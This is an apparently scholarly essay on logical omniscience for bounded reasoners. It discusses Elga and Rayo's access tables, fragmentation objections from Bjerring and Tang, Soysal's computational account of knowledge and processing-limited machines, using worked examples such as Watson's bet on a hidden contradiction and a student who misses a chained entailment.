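Letting credence fall a little at each step, say by up to 0.001, would allow someone to have a credence of 0.9 in the axioms and 0.3 in a theorem 600 steps away. But it would also let her be slightly more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny" with both sentences in front of her. And it would forbid a large drop across any short proof, even though short proofs can be very hard to find.

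Skipper and Bjerring argue in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that older proposals each faced one side of this dilemma. In 1983 Daniel Garber restricted a person's credences to the sentences relevant to the problem at hand. But these still include every sentence she could build from the relevant vocabulary with "and", "or" and "not", so she must work out the logic of some very long ones. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested that people need to respect only the logical facts they know. Nobody would then have to be omniscient, but a person who failed to notice even a glaring contradiction would be doing nothing wrong.

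Incoherent credences also make it harder to calculate what someone should do. Elga and Rayo imagine a person who has to press a piano key with her left hand and could use her ring finger. A theorist could describe that finger as the second from the left or the fourth from the right. If her credences attach to sentences and needn't be coherent, the two descriptions of the option can have different expected values, and the theorist needs a reason to choose one. Learning from experience raises the same difficulty. Someone who walks outside on a sunny, windy day might update on "sunny and windy" or on "windy and sunny", and the two updates could lead to different credences. Elga and Rayo think a theory of this kind needs to answer these questions, though they don't claim that it can't. The questions don't arise on an access table, because the credences attach to sets of worlds, and both descriptions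 of the ring finger pick out the same set.

### Logical information on the rows

Elga and Rayo therefore keep the credence function on each row coherent, and spread a person's knowledge of logic over the rows. A coherent row can leave out some logic, even though every set of worlds obeys it, because a sentence is different from the claim it expresses. In some possible worlds, people use "and" to mean what we mean by "or". On a windy, overcast day in one of those worlds, "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is false. A row can give some credence to such worlds and still be coherent.

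Logical information, as Elga and Rayo call it, rules these worlds out. For example, it includes the information that "it is sunny" is true in any world where "it is sunny and windy" is true. A competent person needs this information in the rows of her table where "it is sunny" and "it is windy" are both salient, but may lack it in other rows. Each obvious entailment then appears somewhere in her table, but no row has to contain them all. The chain argument doesn't apply, because it needs one credence function that respects every step.

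They state the requirement exactly for "and", "or" and "not". For each elicitation condition c, let O_c be the set of worlds that are compatible with the logical information that is obvious to the person under c. Row c gives O_c a credence of 1. If the person understands the three words, then for any sentences A and B that are salient under c, the following hold in every world in O_c:

- "not-A" is true exactly when A is not true.
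- "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of A and B is true.
- "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are true.

If the salient sentences are "S" and "W and R", the entailment from "S and (W and R)" to "W and R" counts as obvious, but the entailment from "W and R" to "R" does not, because "R" isn't salient. Elga and Rayo defend the idea that someone could attend to "W and R" without attending to "R" by pointing out that we can attend to a forest without attending to each tree. They accept a referee's point that attending to a sentence without attending to its parts is more plausible for long sentences than for one as short as "W and R".

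They also prove that this requirement on words holds exactly when every table that fits the person's logical information obeys the usual rules of probability for salient sentences and for the compounds built directly from them. For example, her credences in A and in "not-A" must add up to 1, and her credence in "A and B" can't exceed her credence in A. One half of the proof is by substitution. For the other half, suppose that the logical information leaves open a world in which one of the three words doesn't work in the usual way with salient sentences. Then some table that fits the information gives that world a credence of at least 0.99 and breaks one of the rules of probability. Without the restriction to salient sentences, the same reasoning leads back to full logical omniscience.

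The logical information in this model concerns particular sentences. Bjerring and Tang object that people also know general rules of inference, and that if a row includes such a rule, the agent is again logically omniscient within that row.

### A bet for £5

Moriarty's next plan is to have an associate offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy":

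((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, so the bet is worthless, but we can't expect Watson to see this at a glance. (Garber's restriction would not help him, since the sentence contains only two letters and three logical words.)

What the bet is worth to Watson depends on his starting credence. Elga and Rayo describe a suitable credence function, which treats the truth of each sentence as the toss of a separate fair coin and then excludes the outcomes that conflict with the logical information on the row. If only the whole sentence is salient, nothing on Watson's row connects it with its parts, so his credence in it is 0.5. The expected value of buying the bet is then 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45, so he should buy it if he has to decide at once.

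Instead he thinks, which Elga and Rayo model as a series of new elicitation conditions, each making different sentences salient. Whenever Watson enters a new condition, every row of his table conditionalises on the logical information that is obvious in it, dropping the worlds that the information rules out and rescaling the credences of the rest so that they add up to 1. Elga and Rayo's first two steps are below, and Watson can complete the analysis in five more.

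| Watson attends to | He learns | Credence in the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "S" and "not-W" | "S and not-W" is true exactly when both parts are | 0.5 |
| "S and not-W" and "S" | "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when "S" is | 0.5 |
| "S" and "W" | "W and S" and "S and W" are each true exactly when "S" and "W" both are | 0.5 |
| "W and S" | "not-(W and S)" is true exactly when "S" and "W" are not both true | 0.5 |
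| "S and W" and "W" | "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when "W" is | 0.5 |
| "not-(W and S)" and "(S and W) or W" | The second half of the sentence is true exactly when "W" is true and "S" is not | 0.5 |
| The two halves of the sentence | The whole sentence is true only if "S" is both true and not true | 0 |

The expected value of buying is now 0 × £100 − £5 = −£5, and Watson declines.

Watson's credence stays at 0.5 for six steps because the coin-toss credences don't connect the whole sentence with its halves until he attends to both halves together. If Moriarty's associate hurried him after the sixth step, he would still value the bet at £45, though most people would be suspicious by then. If Watson instead began by attending to the two halves, he would learn that both have to be true. His credence would fall to 0.25 at once, and the bet would be worth £20 to him.

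Egan questions why each insight has to change every row. A change to the row Watson is on would explain why he turns down the bet. Expecting people to carry each insight into every other situation is also very demanding, and Egan suggests that we might judge this separately, or as a matter of degree. Most of us have worked something out at a desk and then missed the same point in conversation the next day. Elga and Rayo call their account a toy model. They assume that Watson has a perfect memory, and say that a more general version would probably not update every row.

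### Deciding what to think about

When he first hears of the bet, Watson can buy it, decline it or think about it. Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an option like any other, so Watson should think if doing so has the highest expected utility on his current row. Suppose he expects that a few minutes' thought will show him whether the sentence is true. He has credence 0.5 that he will find it true, buy the bet and gain £95, and credence 0.5 that he will find it false and decline. The expected value of thinking first is therefore £47.50, only £2.50 more than that of buying at once. If he would give up more than £2.50 to avoid a few minutes' effort, he should buy at once, as Moriarty hopes. If the bet cost £50, buying at once would have an expected value of zero and thinking first would have an expected value of £25.

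The same rule applies in the middle of a train of thought. Watson can attend to a part of the sentence he hasn't looked at, go back to one he has just looked at, or dwell on a sweet childhood memory. Elga and Rayo suppose that he thinks a fresh part is likely to bring new insight and that the other two options are not. If he wants the money enough, he should attend to the fresh part, and a series of such choices will lead him to the contradiction. But he has to value his first steps for the later ones they make possible. On the coin-toss credences, each of his first six steps leaves the bet worth exactly £45, so someone who looked only one step ahead would never begin.

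Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which leads to a regress. As Lin describes it in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, we make every decision in some way, and choosing which way is another decision. People do stop somewhere, and the problem is to explain why it is rational to stop there. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses the regress and a second puzzle, that it sometimes seems rational for people with limited minds to deliberate rationally and then act irrationally. Watson would be an example if he rationally decided that six steps were enough and then paid £5 for a contradiction.

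Economists face the regress when they model a person of limited ability as someone who uses the best decision procedure. If she can't find the best action, it seems inconsistent to suppose that she can find the best procedure, and adding a procedure for choosing procedures doesn't help. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, continues the regress beyond every finite level. He shows that this produces a model of how the person perceives all her options, including every way of refining her perceptions. Within that model she must choose the option she perceives as best, so he concludes that the economists' assumption is consistent.

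Elga and Rayo avoid part of the problem by having a theorist ascribe the access table to Watson from outside and use it to judge whether his choice was rational. They don't suppose that Watson multiplies credences by utilities himself. They need the outside perspective anyway, because the theorist has to calculate the value of attending to a sentence on a row where Watson isn't yet attending to it. But weighing up whether to think still takes effort, and they concede that at some point a person seems to have to simply pick an option. This is a bigger problem for a theory meant to guide Watson's choices than for one meant to assess them.

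### Frege before Russell's letter

In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that Frege's system for the foundations of mathematics was inconsistent. Frege had invented the system's logic and introduced its vocabulary, so he was as competent with both as anyone could be. The inconsistency came from an axiom called Basic Law V, which committed Frege to the view that every concept has an extension, the collection of things that fall under it. Russell considered the concept of being a collection that doesn't belong to itself. If this concept has an extension, the extension belongs to itself exactly when it doesn't.

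On Elga and Rayo's account, Frege was competent because every obvious inference in his system appeared somewhere in his access table. However, no single row contained all of them. He could access the information that Basic Law V entails Russell's instance only when that instance was salient, and it had never been salient to him before he opened the letter. The rows without that information gave low credence to some simple claims about his own system, but this doesn't mean he doubted those claims, any more than the man with the crossword doubted that "dreamt" was a word.

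But the missing information is about words such as "and" and "not". An objector can say that Frege was wrong about extensions and not just about language. The model also seems unable to represent his mistake. No possible world contains an extension for every concept, so the claim that every concept has an extension gets a credence of 0 in every row.

The model inherits this difficulty from Stalnaker's claim that apparent ignorance of a necessary truth is really ignorance about words. Some everyday cases do work this way. Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows how warm it is, but not which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, applies the idea to Ola, who doesn't know that 5,801 is prime.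 There is only one necessarily true proposition, the set of all worlds, and Ola already believes it. She doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses that proposition, and whether it does varies from world to world. For each mathematical sentence, there is a different fact of this kind that a person may or may not know.

It sounds wrong to say that Ola has a problem with words, but Soysal thinks it sounds better on a view of mathematics that goes back to Rudolf Carnap. On this view, mathematicians find out which sentences follow from axioms that fix the meanings of their terms. Someone can know the axioms, and so understand the language, without knowing whether a given sentence follows from them.

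Elga and Rayo reply differently, agreeing that Frege had a false belief about extensions but denying that any row has to give its content a high credence. By their rule of thumb, he had the belief if his table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that goes with it. Someone who believes that every concept has an extension will say so when asked and draw inferences from that sentence, and Frege's table predicts both. They argue that most of the behaviour that goes with a mathematical belief involves language, even though the belief is about something other than language. Similarly, the belief that there is beer in the fridge leads people to say so, but it is still about beer.

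The reply works best for a belief as abstract as Frege's. Other mistaken mathematical beliefs affect what people physically do. Hartry Field, whose example Bjerring and Tang report, considers one person who thinks it possible to trisect a 60-degree angle and another who thinks that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are necessarily false, so both correspond to the empty set of worlds, but the first person will reach for a compass and the second for coloured pencils. A theorist could add other information to the rows, for instance about what people usually do when they say they are going to "trisect" something. Field doubts that attitudes to sentences can explain the difference, and appealing to them does seem a roundabout way to explain why somebody picks up a compass.

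Schwarz describes a mistake that doesn't involve words. He makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knew where every piece could go, and a friend who explained the checkmate would not be telling him anything new. Schwarz concludes that his problem was access rather than ignorance. Elga and Rayo can accept that, since their theory is about access, but their requirement on "and", "or" and "not" doesn't explain this failure. To explain it, they would need to say how his knowledge of the board is divided between rows.

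### A card from a shuffled deck

The local requirement is much weaker than logical omniscience, but Dogramaci showed Elga and Rayo that ordinary people would often violate it. A poker player is about to be dealt a card from a shuffled deck. The only salient sentences are "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". She gives the first a credence of 4/52, the second 13/52, and "the card is an ace and a heart" 1/52. The requirement then fixes her credence in "the card is an ace or a heart" at 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. If she forgets to subtract the ace of hearts and arrives at 17/52, she violates the requirement. Elga and Rayo agree that in many contexts we wouldn't call her irrational.

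The example also shows how hard it would be to relax the requirement. Each row is coherent about sets of worlds, so the arithmetic follows if "and" and "or" work normally with the two salient sentences. The player can have a credence of 17/52 only if her row allows for the possibility that one of these words does not work normally. But she has counted a card twice, and nobody would think she was unsure what "or" means. The objection about words is harder to answer here than it was for Frege, because the model can represent a slip in arithmetic only as a doubt about language.

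Egan makes the related complaint that Elga and Rayo still test logical competence on a pass-or-fail basis. Everybody fails the test in standard decision theory. Elga and Rayo replace it with an easier one, but everyone Egan knows would fail that too, including some very good logicians. He suspects that we want a measure with degrees. Elga and Rayo say that a realistic account of what is obvious to human beings would probably be too messy for a neat formula, and that different discussions call for different standards.

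### Letting credences catch up

Skipper and Bjerring keep a single credence function, allow it to be incoherent, and ask what the person could do about the incoherence with a limited amount of reasoning. They measure her ability by the number of inference steps she can perform, n, and say that A n-entails B when someone can get from A to B in at most n steps. Suppose that the only rule lets us infer either part of an "and" sentence. We can then get from "(S and W) and (S and W)" to "S and W" in one step, and from "S and W" to "S" in another. A person who can manage only one step may miss that the first sentence entails "S". In general, A can n-entail B and B can n-entail C without A n-entailing C, so a person can be competent at each step without being logically omniscient.

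Skipper and Bjerring's model spreads a person's credence over worlds that may be impossible. Any set of sentences, however inconsistent, can count as an impossible world. When the person reasons, she replaces each world with one that also contains some sentences she can reach from it in n steps, and her credence in the old world transfers to the new one. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, then some course of reasoning of at most n steps will bring her credence in B to at least x. For example, if she is 70% confident that it is raining, one step can make her at least 70% confident that it is raining or snowing.

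Skipper and Bjerring have to change some standard definitions. Bayesians usually define a person's credence in A given B as her credence in "A and B" divided by her credence in B. In an impossible world, A and B can both be true while "A and B" is not. Skipper and Bjerring therefore count the worlds in which A and B are both true, whether or not "A and B" is, and with this definition they recover Bayes' theorem. They offer no rule for choosing actions, and anyone who added one would have to deal with the pianist's two descriptions of her ring finger. Schwarz doubts impossible worlds more generally. No account of the impossible situation he had in mind when he overlooked the checkmate seems plausible to him, including one in which his opponent's bishop couldn't move.

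Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what people can infer, not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people ought to do only what they can, the model at least limits what we may demand of them. They doubt that a formal theory should demand more, since a person who drew every conclusion within her reach would fill her mind with trivia.

Dogramaci also prefers rules about how credences should change, and does make demands, but only about what a person is considering or ought to consider. Suppose she is considering two sentences and is in a position to know that the first is true only if the second is. If her credence in the second is lower than her credence in the first, she must raise the one or lower the other. The rule resembles Elga and Rayo's requirement on salient sentences, and Dogramaci expects the right overall theory to include both views.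 Elga and Rayo call the approach of giving rules for changing credences attractive, and say their own proposal could supply constraints for it.

The theories differ over someone who would pay more for a bet on "it is sunny and windy" than for the same bet on "it is sunny". Under Elga and Rayo's requirement, she already fails to understand "and" if "it is sunny" and "it is windy" are both salient to her. Dogramaci's rule requires her to correct her credences if she is considering both of the sentences she could bet on. In Skipper and Bjerring's model, she is one step away from being able to correct them.

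## Three formulas: seeing each step of a proof and missing the conclusion

A student is working with three logical formulas, s1, s2 and s3. When someone asks her whether s1 entails s2, she sees that it does. She also sees that s2 entails s3. But she doesn't see that s1 entails s3. Elga and Rayo designed their theory for people like her, who are competent at logic without knowing everything that follows from what they know. Bjerring and Tang argue that the theory has no room for her. (The version with three formulas comes from *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, which simplifies theirs.)

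Bjerring and Tang's objection applies to anyone who, like Stalnaker and Lewis, divides a mind into fragments and treats each fragment as a set of possible worlds. Earlier critics attacked the idea that minds are fragmented, or the idea that ignorance of logic is ignorance about words. Bjerring and Tang accept both ideas for the sake of argument and try to show that, even together, they imply that people know far more than they do.

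### Local omniscience

One of their examples is about a football match. Suppose a fan has three pieces of information in a single fragment: that "it rains" is true, that "if it rains, then AC Milan's game will be cancelled" is true, and that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are both true, so is "B" (modus ponens). In every world that fits all three, "AC Milan's game will be cancelled" is true, so the fan has that information in the same fragment. She can miss the conclusion only if the three pieces are in different fragments.

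Bjerring and Tang generalise this into a result they call local omniscience. If a conclusion C can be derived from some premises by some rules of inference, and a person knows all of those premises and rules in fragment F, then she knows C in F.

The proof goes through the derivation line by line. Fragment F is the set of worlds that the person has not ruled out in that part of her mind. Since she knows the premises, they are true in every world in F. Since she knows the rules, the rules lead only from truths to truths in every world in F. The first new line of the derivation follows from the premises by one of the rules, so it is also true in every world in F, which means she knows it in F. Each later line follows by one of the rules from the premises and earlier lines, so she knows it in F too. This includes the conclusion, C, however long the derivation is.

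Stalnaker introduced fragments to explain how a logic student can know the axioms and rules of a system without knowing its theorems. By this result, the explanation works only if none of the student's fragments contains the axioms and the rules together. Limiting each fragment to a few of them hardly helps, because two premises and the usual rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complex theorems. Bjerring and Tang add that the number of theorems matters less than the fact that the model gives the student effortless knowledge of things people can find out only by long reasoning.

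### Two ways to block the result

A defender of fragments could deny that anyone ever has even a few premises and rules in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation. They know of no findings in cognitive science that suggest it, and the cases that philosophers use to motivate fragmentation are much milder. For example, Lewis described a man who is disposed to act both as if he were deathly ill and as if he were perfectly healthy, and two fragments are enough to account for him.

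As Bjerring and Tang acknowledge, this point has limited force against Elga and Rayo, who don't claim that their rows match anything in the brain. Bjerring and Tang also object that if fragmentation were extreme, we couldn't count on people to do even the simplest reasoning. Suppose someone knows in one fragment that "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" are both true. If her knowledge of modus ponens can always be in another fragment, we can't predict that she will accept "There are many fountains in Rome". Philosophers who believe in fragments usually want to say that people are at least this rational.

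Schwarz made a related complaint in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* (2004), arguing that fragmentation has to show up in what people do. Some of a person's actions must make best sense if she believes P and others if she doesn't, and a change of mind must not explain the difference. A split-brain patient who points correctly at an object while sincerely saying that he has no idea where it is might meet these conditions. But if a man says he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, you will first suspect that he means something unusual by "vegetarian". If every calculation joined two fragments, almost every mathematical belief would need its own fragment, and Schwarz saw no reason to posit so many except that it would solve the problem of deduction.

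The other way to block the result is to distinguish knowing a rule in general from knowing its instances. Someone can know that modus ponens holds for any two sentences without knowing that it holds for two particular ones. Similarly, a student may accept that every formula of the form A → (B → A) is true, where the arrow means "if ..., then", and fail to notice that (p → not-q) → (r → (p → not-q)) has that form. So perhaps the logic student knows her rules in general but doesn't know the one instance she needs on line 40.

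Bjerring and Tang reply that students usually miss an instance because they haven't fully grasped the form of a complicated formula. This explanation doesn't apply to the person in their result, who understands her premises and doesn't just take a teacher's word that they are true. They also reject the suggestion that only logicians know rules in general, because first-year students learn them, and a first-year course shouldn't be enough to make anyone omniscient.

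The reply about grasping the form seems too hasty as an account of psychology, since someone can understand two long formulas and still not notice that one of them appears, symbol for symbol, inside the other. The possible-worlds model can't represent this oversight. Whether one string of symbols contains another doesn't vary from world to world, so on this model everyone knows whether it does. Soysal uses the same feature of the model in another version of the problem. If a formula is derivable from certain axioms by certain rules, that is a necessary truth, so on this model Ola, the imaginary student, already knows that the formula is derivable. If she also knows that the axioms are true, and that whatever is derivable from true axioms by those rules is true, the model implies that she knows every theorem.

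### The general rule and the salient sentence

Bjerring and Tang then turn to access tables. Suppose that S1 and S2 obviously entail S3 by some rule, and that S2 and S3 obviously entail S4 by the same rule. To avoid omniscience, a row must be able to respect the first step without respecting the second. But if the row contains the general rule and the information that all these sentences are instances of it, it must respect both steps and every later one. They conclude that if a row respects obvious entailments, it respects all entailments that depend on the rules it contains.

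This conclusion doesn't follow from Elga and Rayo's requirement, which concerns only the sentences that are salient under a condition and the compounds built directly from them. They describe a table that meets the requirement without omniscience. On the coin-toss credences they give Watson, if n sentences are salient to him and some part of Moriarty's sentence is not among them, his credence in the contradiction is at least 1/2ⁿ. So the objection also needs the premise that a row can contain a general rule. Bjerring and Tang think that any good model must allow this. Mathematics students know that for any numbers x, y and z, if x > y and y > z, then x > z, and they use this rule to solve problems. Denying that they know it, just to protect the model, would be ad hoc.

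A referee suggested to Bjerring and Tang that knowing a rule might be more like having a habit. On this view, someone knows modus ponens if, when she has "A" in one fragment and "if A, then B" in another, she generally ends up with "B" in a third. Bjerring and Tang reply that the view requires an account of how fragments combine to produce new knowledge. They add that a person with the habit might also know the rule as a general fact, which is enough for their objection.

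Elga and Rayo do not appear to have published a reply. They could adapt what they say about Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension even though none of his rows gave that claim a high credence. By the same standard, a student believes in modus ponens if her table as a whole predicts that she will state the rule, defend it and apply it to short examples. The row for stating the rule would need only the information that the sentence expressing the rule is true. That sentence is true in some worlds because it means something else there, so the row doesn't have to contain every instance of the rule. This would avoid omniscience, but it is hard to believe of a student who fully understands the rule and has no doubt about what the sentence means.

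Elga and Rayo could also reply that S4 isn't salient. Bjerring and Tang anticipate this and choose an example in which S3 is "S1 and S2" and S4 is "S2 and (S1 and S2)". Every part of S4 is salient, and Bjerring and Tang don't see why a slightly longer sentence wouldn't be. But if compounds of salient sentences were always salient, anyone attending to S1 would also be attending to "S1 and S1", "S1 and (S1 and S1)", and so on without end. Elga and Rayo assume that only finitely many sentences are salient at a time, so some compound of salient sentences isn't salient. They don't say which is the first, and it presumably differs between people. This makes their notion of salience vague, but it doesn't make the theory inconsistent.

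### The student's access table

We can test the objection with a small table. Let s1 be "S and (W and R)", s2 be "W and R", and s3 be "R", where S, W and R stand for "it is sunny", "it is windy" and "it is raining". Nobody would miss these entailments, but they can stand in for harder ones. Suppose the student's credences start out as coin tosses, as Watson's did. The table shows her credence in each formula, supposing an earlier one is true. A credence of 1 means that the row contains the entailment.

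| Elicitation condition | s2, given s1 | s3, given s2 | s3, given s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares s1 with s2; "S" and "W and R" salient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compares s2 with s3; "W" and "R" salient | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compares s1 with s3; only those two formulas salient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compares all three; "S", "W", "R" and "W and R" salient | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The 0.25 is there because the student now knows that "W and R" needs two coins to come up heads, and nothing on that row connects it with s1.)

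Without the last row, the table describes the student well. She gets each step right when she looks at it and is unsure about the conclusion in each remaining row. In the last row she can't be less than certain of the conclusion, because no coherent credence function can have a 1 in each of the first two columns and less than 1 in the third. So the theory allows her to miss the conclusion as long as she never has both steps in mind at once.

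*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* assumes that she does at some point, on the grounds that if both entailments are obvious to her, there should be a condition under which she has access to both. This doesn't follow if the two entailments are on different rows, just as being able to lift either of two suitcases doesn't mean being able to lift both at once. The paper also considers the reply that she might have access to the conclusion under one condition but not others. It answers that if she can't act on the conclusion under any condition, no row should contain it. That is correct, and no row does contain it in the table without the last row.

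With only three formulas, we can easily create the condition on the last row by writing both steps on one line. But it would then be very odd for the student to miss the conclusion, so the last row seems to describe her correctly. The objection is more troubling for a proof with 40 steps, all in front of her on a single page. Elga and Rayo would have to say that she isn't attending to all 40, which is probably true.

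The table changes when the student starts to think. In Elga and Rayo's model, whatever logical information becomes obvious under one condition spreads to every row. Here is what happens to the third row, for comparing s1 with s3:

| Stage | s2, given s1 | s3, given s2 | s3, given s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After she has compared s1 with s2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After she has also compared s2 with s3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

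She is now certain that s3 is true if s1 is, although she has never looked at the two formulas together. The student in the original case had already seen both steps, so if information spreads in this way, she could not have missed the conclusion.

This result is roughly right for someone who reads a proof from top to bottom, since a careful reader does accept the theorem by the last line, but it is wrong when the steps are out of order. A teacher might write each of the 40 steps on a separate flashcard, shuffle the cards and go through them with a student over a week. If the student gets every card right, the model implies that she ends up certain that the first formula entails the last, even if she never noticed that the cards formed a chain.

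Elga and Rayo can appeal to their caveat that a fuller model would probably not update every row. But insights must still spread to some rows, or Watson could never have found the contradiction in Moriarty's sentence. The theory therefore needs a rule for how far each insight spreads, under which the reader of the proof reaches the theorem and the student with the flashcards doesn't. Such a rule seems hard to write without saying something about memory, order and effort, details that Elga and Rayo had hoped to leave open.

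### A chess player with the whole board in view

Soysal accepts that people can be fragmented but denies that every failure to see a consequence is a case of fragmentation. Suppose that Ola is trying to prove a formula. She has written down all the axioms and rules, and she says she is looking for a proof because she knows that whatever is derivable from the axioms is true. She is doing one task, in one context, with everything she needs in front of her. The person who can't think of "dreamt" while doing a crossword can use his knowledge of the word for an easier task but not for a harder one, whereas Ola is using the axioms for the same task she fails at.

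Soysal makes the same point about chess. People don't stop knowing the rules or the positions of the pieces when they start to play. Schwarz made this point in 2004 about an imagined bad move of his own. If fragmentation explains the move, he must have been ignorant of the rules or the position in the fragment that guided it. He rejected this because he had taken both into account. A reader objected that a weak player fails because she can look only a few moves ahead, not because she is ignorant of the rules or the position. Schwarz answered that the fragmentation strategy can't allow for this, since it explains every missed consequence as a failure to bring premises together.

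The same problem arises for access tables, because a row that contained all the rules and the full position would also contain the best move. Elga and Rayo would have to say that no row contains both. A player looks at the bishop, then the king, then the square between them, and each glance makes different facts accessible. This is a fair description of how people look at a chessboard, but an arbiter might have only to say whether a proposed move is legal. A competent arbiter can do this for any move, so if the task has a single row, that row must contain the rules and the position, and the arbiter should be able to play perfectly. To avoid this, the table needs a separate row for each proposed move, which makes it long, though still fairly systematic.

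Soysal's own solution is to change the theory of knowledge. On the simplest version, Ola knows that a formula is true if she meets two conditions. Her state must carry the information, in the possible-worlds sense, that the formula is true. She must also have an algorithm that reliably produces the answer "true" when she is asked about the formula, within a set limit on time, attention or energy. An algorithm here is any step-by-step procedure, so calculating the answer and looking it up in memory both count. If Ola works out that 197 × 49 = 9,653 and her friend Pars has memorised it, both know the result, but only Ola's knowledge shows that she can do arithmetic.

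On this view, information is still closed under entailment, but knowledge isn't. The student's algorithm might take less than a minute to confirm that s1 entails s2, and the same for s2 and s3, but an hour to confirm that s1 entails s3. If the limit is ten minutes, she knows the two steps but not the conclusion. A later version of the account replaces the answer "true" with any behaviour that serves her desires in tasks involving the formula, such as using it in another proof. Soysal leaves open how to decide which tasks matter for a belief that isn't about a sentence.

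### Machines that run out of time

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, published in January 2026, accepts the objection to fragments and instead explains limited access by processing, which it illustrates with simple machines. One of these, which Stalnaker had imagined, takes two whole numbers as input. Part A detects whether the first number is odd or even, and part B does the same for the second. If the numbers are 1,571 and 1,591, both parts register "odd". Together these facts imply that the sum is even, but the parts aren't connected, and the machine has no output that it produces exactly when the sum is even.

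If we add a part C that gives one signal when A and B agree and another when they differ, C's signal shows whether the sum is even, because a sum is even exactly when both numbers are odd or both are even. The machine now has access to that information in the paper's sense, because its behaviour can depend on it. The access is still limited to particular behaviours. Goldbach's conjecture implies that, above 4, the even numbers are exactly the sums of two odd primes. Even if the conjecture is true, a machine that prints "The sum is even" at the right moments may have no tendency to print "The sum is the sum of two odd primes".

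Connecting the parts also makes some information inaccessible. If C alone controls the output, the machine responds to two even numbers just as it responds to two odd ones, so nothing it does depends on whether the first number is even. Part A still registers this, but because of the wiring the machine can't use it. The paper argues that the information can't be in a fragment, since a fragment has to guide behaviour under some possible condition and this information guides it under none.

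Stalnaker would have agreed about this example. He pointed out that the machine also carries information about whether each number is prime, that it can't use this information either, and that fragmentation isn't the reason. He thought that some limits on access come from fragmentation and others from a lack of computing power. The paper attributes all of them to processing.

Its machine for the three formulas takes one formula in part A and another in part B. Part C then applies a rule of inference repeatedly, starting with the first formula, until it reaches the second or time runs out. If it reaches the second, the machine reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops without reporting anything. Suppose that the limit is 10 seconds, and that getting from s1 to s2 takes 6 seconds and getting from s2 to s3 takes another 6. The machine will report both of these entailments,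 but not that s1 entails s3, because getting from s1 to s3 takes 12 seconds. With a limit of 15 seconds, it would report all three.

The paper says that this machine gets the case right and fragmentation gets it wrong, because nothing in the machine is a coherent credence function. But we could describe the machine with an access table that has one row for each pair of formulas. The row for s1 and s2 would contain the first entailment, the row for s2 and s3 the second, and the row for s1 and s3 neither. This is the student's table without its last row. Fragmentation makes the wrong prediction only if "comparing two formulas" counts as a single condition, so part of the disagreement is about how finely to divide conditions. Elga and Rayo could accept that the time limit explains why the machine has this table. The machine does have one clear advantage, which is that we can work out from the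 speeds and the limit which rows will be blank, whereas a theorist who has only the table must find out by asking.

The paper also raises the closure objection against Lewis's example of the street and the railway, which the next section discusses. It acknowledges that its own approach lacks a general principle for which information a person must have access to, under which conditions and for which behaviours, in order to believe something. Requiring access under all conditions would be too strict. The relevant information also can't always be the content of the belief. That 1,571 and 1,591 have an even sum is a necessary truth, which rules out no possibilities, so the paper substitutes the information that the *current inputs* have an even sum, which could have been false. Philosophers also have to discover a person's inner workings, whereas they can make up those of an imaginary machine.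 As a starting point, the paper cites a model by Solaki, Berto and Smets, in which different rules of inference take different amounts of mental effort, and Cherniak's work on human memory.

### Three facts and eight facts

Fragmentation also has trouble with Schwarz's 2026 observation that people can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with the digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. His daughter already knew each of these facts but hadn't put them together.

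A fragmentation theorist could copy this pattern by giving a person one fragment for every group of three facts. Eight facts would then need 56 fragments, and 30 facts would need 4,060. But the theorist would have chosen the number three to fit the data, and the model wouldn't explain why people stop at three. It would also still credit people with too much knowledge, because local omniscience means that each fragment contains everything derivable from its three facts, including consequences that take a hundred steps to reach. How hard a conclusion is to see depends on how much work it takes to reach as well as on how many facts go into it.

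Processing limits explain this better, at least in outline. If each further fact takes time to fit in, a person with a fixed amount of time will manage just a few. But time is only one obstacle. Schwarz thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the format a task needs from a memory that stores it in many formats. Someone can fail at this because the conversion is too difficult or because the memory is badly indexed. The machine with the time limit has neither problem, because somebody gives it exactly the two formulas it has to compare.

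### Questions and impossible worlds

Yalcin's and Hoek's theories index beliefs to questions, and each question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Elga and Rayo describe these theories as close relatives of their own that use such divisions, instead of access tables, to represent which propositions a person can access.

The question of which of s1 and s2 are true has four possible answers, and the student has ruled out one of them, that s1 is true and s2 is false. She has also ruled out one answer to the corresponding question about s2 and s3, that s2 is true and s3 is false. But she may not have ruled out any of the four answers about s1 and s3, because that is a third question. The question of which of all three formulas are true has eight possible answers. Her two steps rule out four of them, and in the remaining four, s3 is true if s1 is. So the theory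 predicts that she will miss the conclusion while she keeps the questions separate and see it once she combines them.

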